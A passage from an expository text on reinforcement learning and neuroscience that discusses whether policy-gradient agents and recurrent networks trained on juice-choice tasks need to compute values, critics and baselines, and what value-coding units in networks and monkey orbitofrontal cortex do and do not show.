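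Values don't determine a policy either, because a chooser can break ties between equally valued actions in any way. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a set of experts that all share one simple action-value function but break ties by different, very complicated rules. To reproduce an expert's policy, a learner must represent that expert's rule, but it can represent the values with a family of functions that has only two parameters. So computing values can sometimes be the easier way to choose well, though not the only way.

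### Training with and without a critic

Policy-gradient methods change a network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In the basic version, the change after each action is proportional to

(reward − baseline) × the gradient of log π(a)

where the gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't alter the average change, but it can make learning much less noisy. *Neural networks subtract and conquer*, a commentary, describes two ways to get a baseline. Thomas Miconi (*Neural networks subtract and conquer*) simply assumed that a prediction of the reward was available, while Francis Song and colleagues trained a second network to produce it.

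The system needs to represent value only if it has a critic, and it matters whether the critic shares a network with the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The state's value also depends on how many parts are left, which doesn't affect the right action.

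When Garcin and colleagues trained separate actors and critics on 16 video games, the actors specialised in information about actions and the critics in information about value. Yet the separate actors held 37% more information about value than a shared network did, probably because the critic's influence on training led the agent into situations where the screen revealed more about future rewards. The actors extracted about the same share of the available information as the shared network. A researcher who decoded value from such an actor could therefore be reading information that was already on the screen.

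*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) allowed for this problem in a study of recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that earlier inputs affect later activity. In a task with continuous movements, the best action depends on the value gradient, which is how value would change if the situation shifted slightly. Adding 100 to every value leaves the gradient unchanged too. After training on reward alone, most of the networks' hidden states carried no more information about the gradient than a linear probe could decode from the state of the environment. Nearly all of them carried more once the researchers also trained them to match the critic's gradient.

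### Recurrent networks that choose between juices

Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained a decision network and a separate value network on a version of the monkeys' juice task. Of the active units in the value network, roughly 60% followed the value of one offer, 20% the chosen value and 20% the choice. Monkey OFC contains the same three groups, but this value network only predicts reward to guide learning, and the decision network can choose without it after training. Finding the three groups in a brain region is therefore weak evidence that the region makes the choice. The decision network also contained units with varied responses, so the experiment doesn't show that it chose without any value signals.

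In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) looked more closely at how such a network chooses by training 20 networks of 256 units on five tasks, including gambles, bundles and choices among three goods. The inputs gave the amount and probability of each good but not its worth, which the networks had to learn from reward. All 20 learned to pick the best offer on more than 90% of trials and developed units encoding offer value, chosen value and choice.

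In a network with a fixed exchange rate between juices, a unit that tracks the amount of a juice can't be distinguished from one that tracks its value. Battista and colleagues therefore trained 50 more networks and varied the relative value of one juice from network to network. Where that juice was worth more, the connections that carried its amount into the network were stronger, and their average strength accounted for 84% of the variation in relative value. When the researchers cut the connections among the units, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still carried information about value. The networks therefore seem to compute values in their input connections and then compare them through the connections among units.

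Some networks were trained only on offers in which amount and probability never varied together, yet they chose well when both varied. Battista and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence that the networks approximate multiplication. Good choices alone would not show that the networks compute a value for each offer. For example, if one offer is a 50% chance of 6 drops of juice and the other is a 60% chance of 4 drops of the same juice, their values are 3 and 2.4. A chooser could pick the first offer without computing either value. The first offer has 1.5 times the amount and five-sixths of the probability, and the product of these ratios is 1.25, which is above 1. The units whose activity tracks a single offer's value are better evidence that these networks did not rely entirely on such comparisons.

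The networks' choices also show why one can't assume the soft-optimal formula. Battista and colleagues described these choices with a curve that depends on the ratio of the two offers' values. With a steepness of 5, it predicts that a network will choose an offer worth 2 over one worth 1 on 97% of trials, but an offer worth 102 over one worth 101 on only 51%. The soft-optimal formula would give the same percentage for both pairs, because the values in each differ by 1. If the ratio curve is right, these policies do depend on the level of the values.

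The actor and critic in Battista and colleagues' networks read from the same units, so training directly shaped those units to carry the information needed to predict reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a critic can dominate a shared network and make its features better for predicting value than for improving the policy. Chosen value would have to be decodable from the networks even if the actor never used it. Silencing the excitatory units that tracked chosen value did make choices less accurate, so the actor depended on those units, though perhaps for other information they carried.

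Researchers could test whether choosing alone leads a network to compute values by training the same networks with a constant baseline instead of a critic. Song and colleagues warn that learning is slower and less reliable this way, so training might take many attempts. If offer value units still appeared, and tracked a good's worth as well as its amount, learning to choose would be enough to explain them. If the units disappeared but the networks still chose as well, the critic would be their more likely source.
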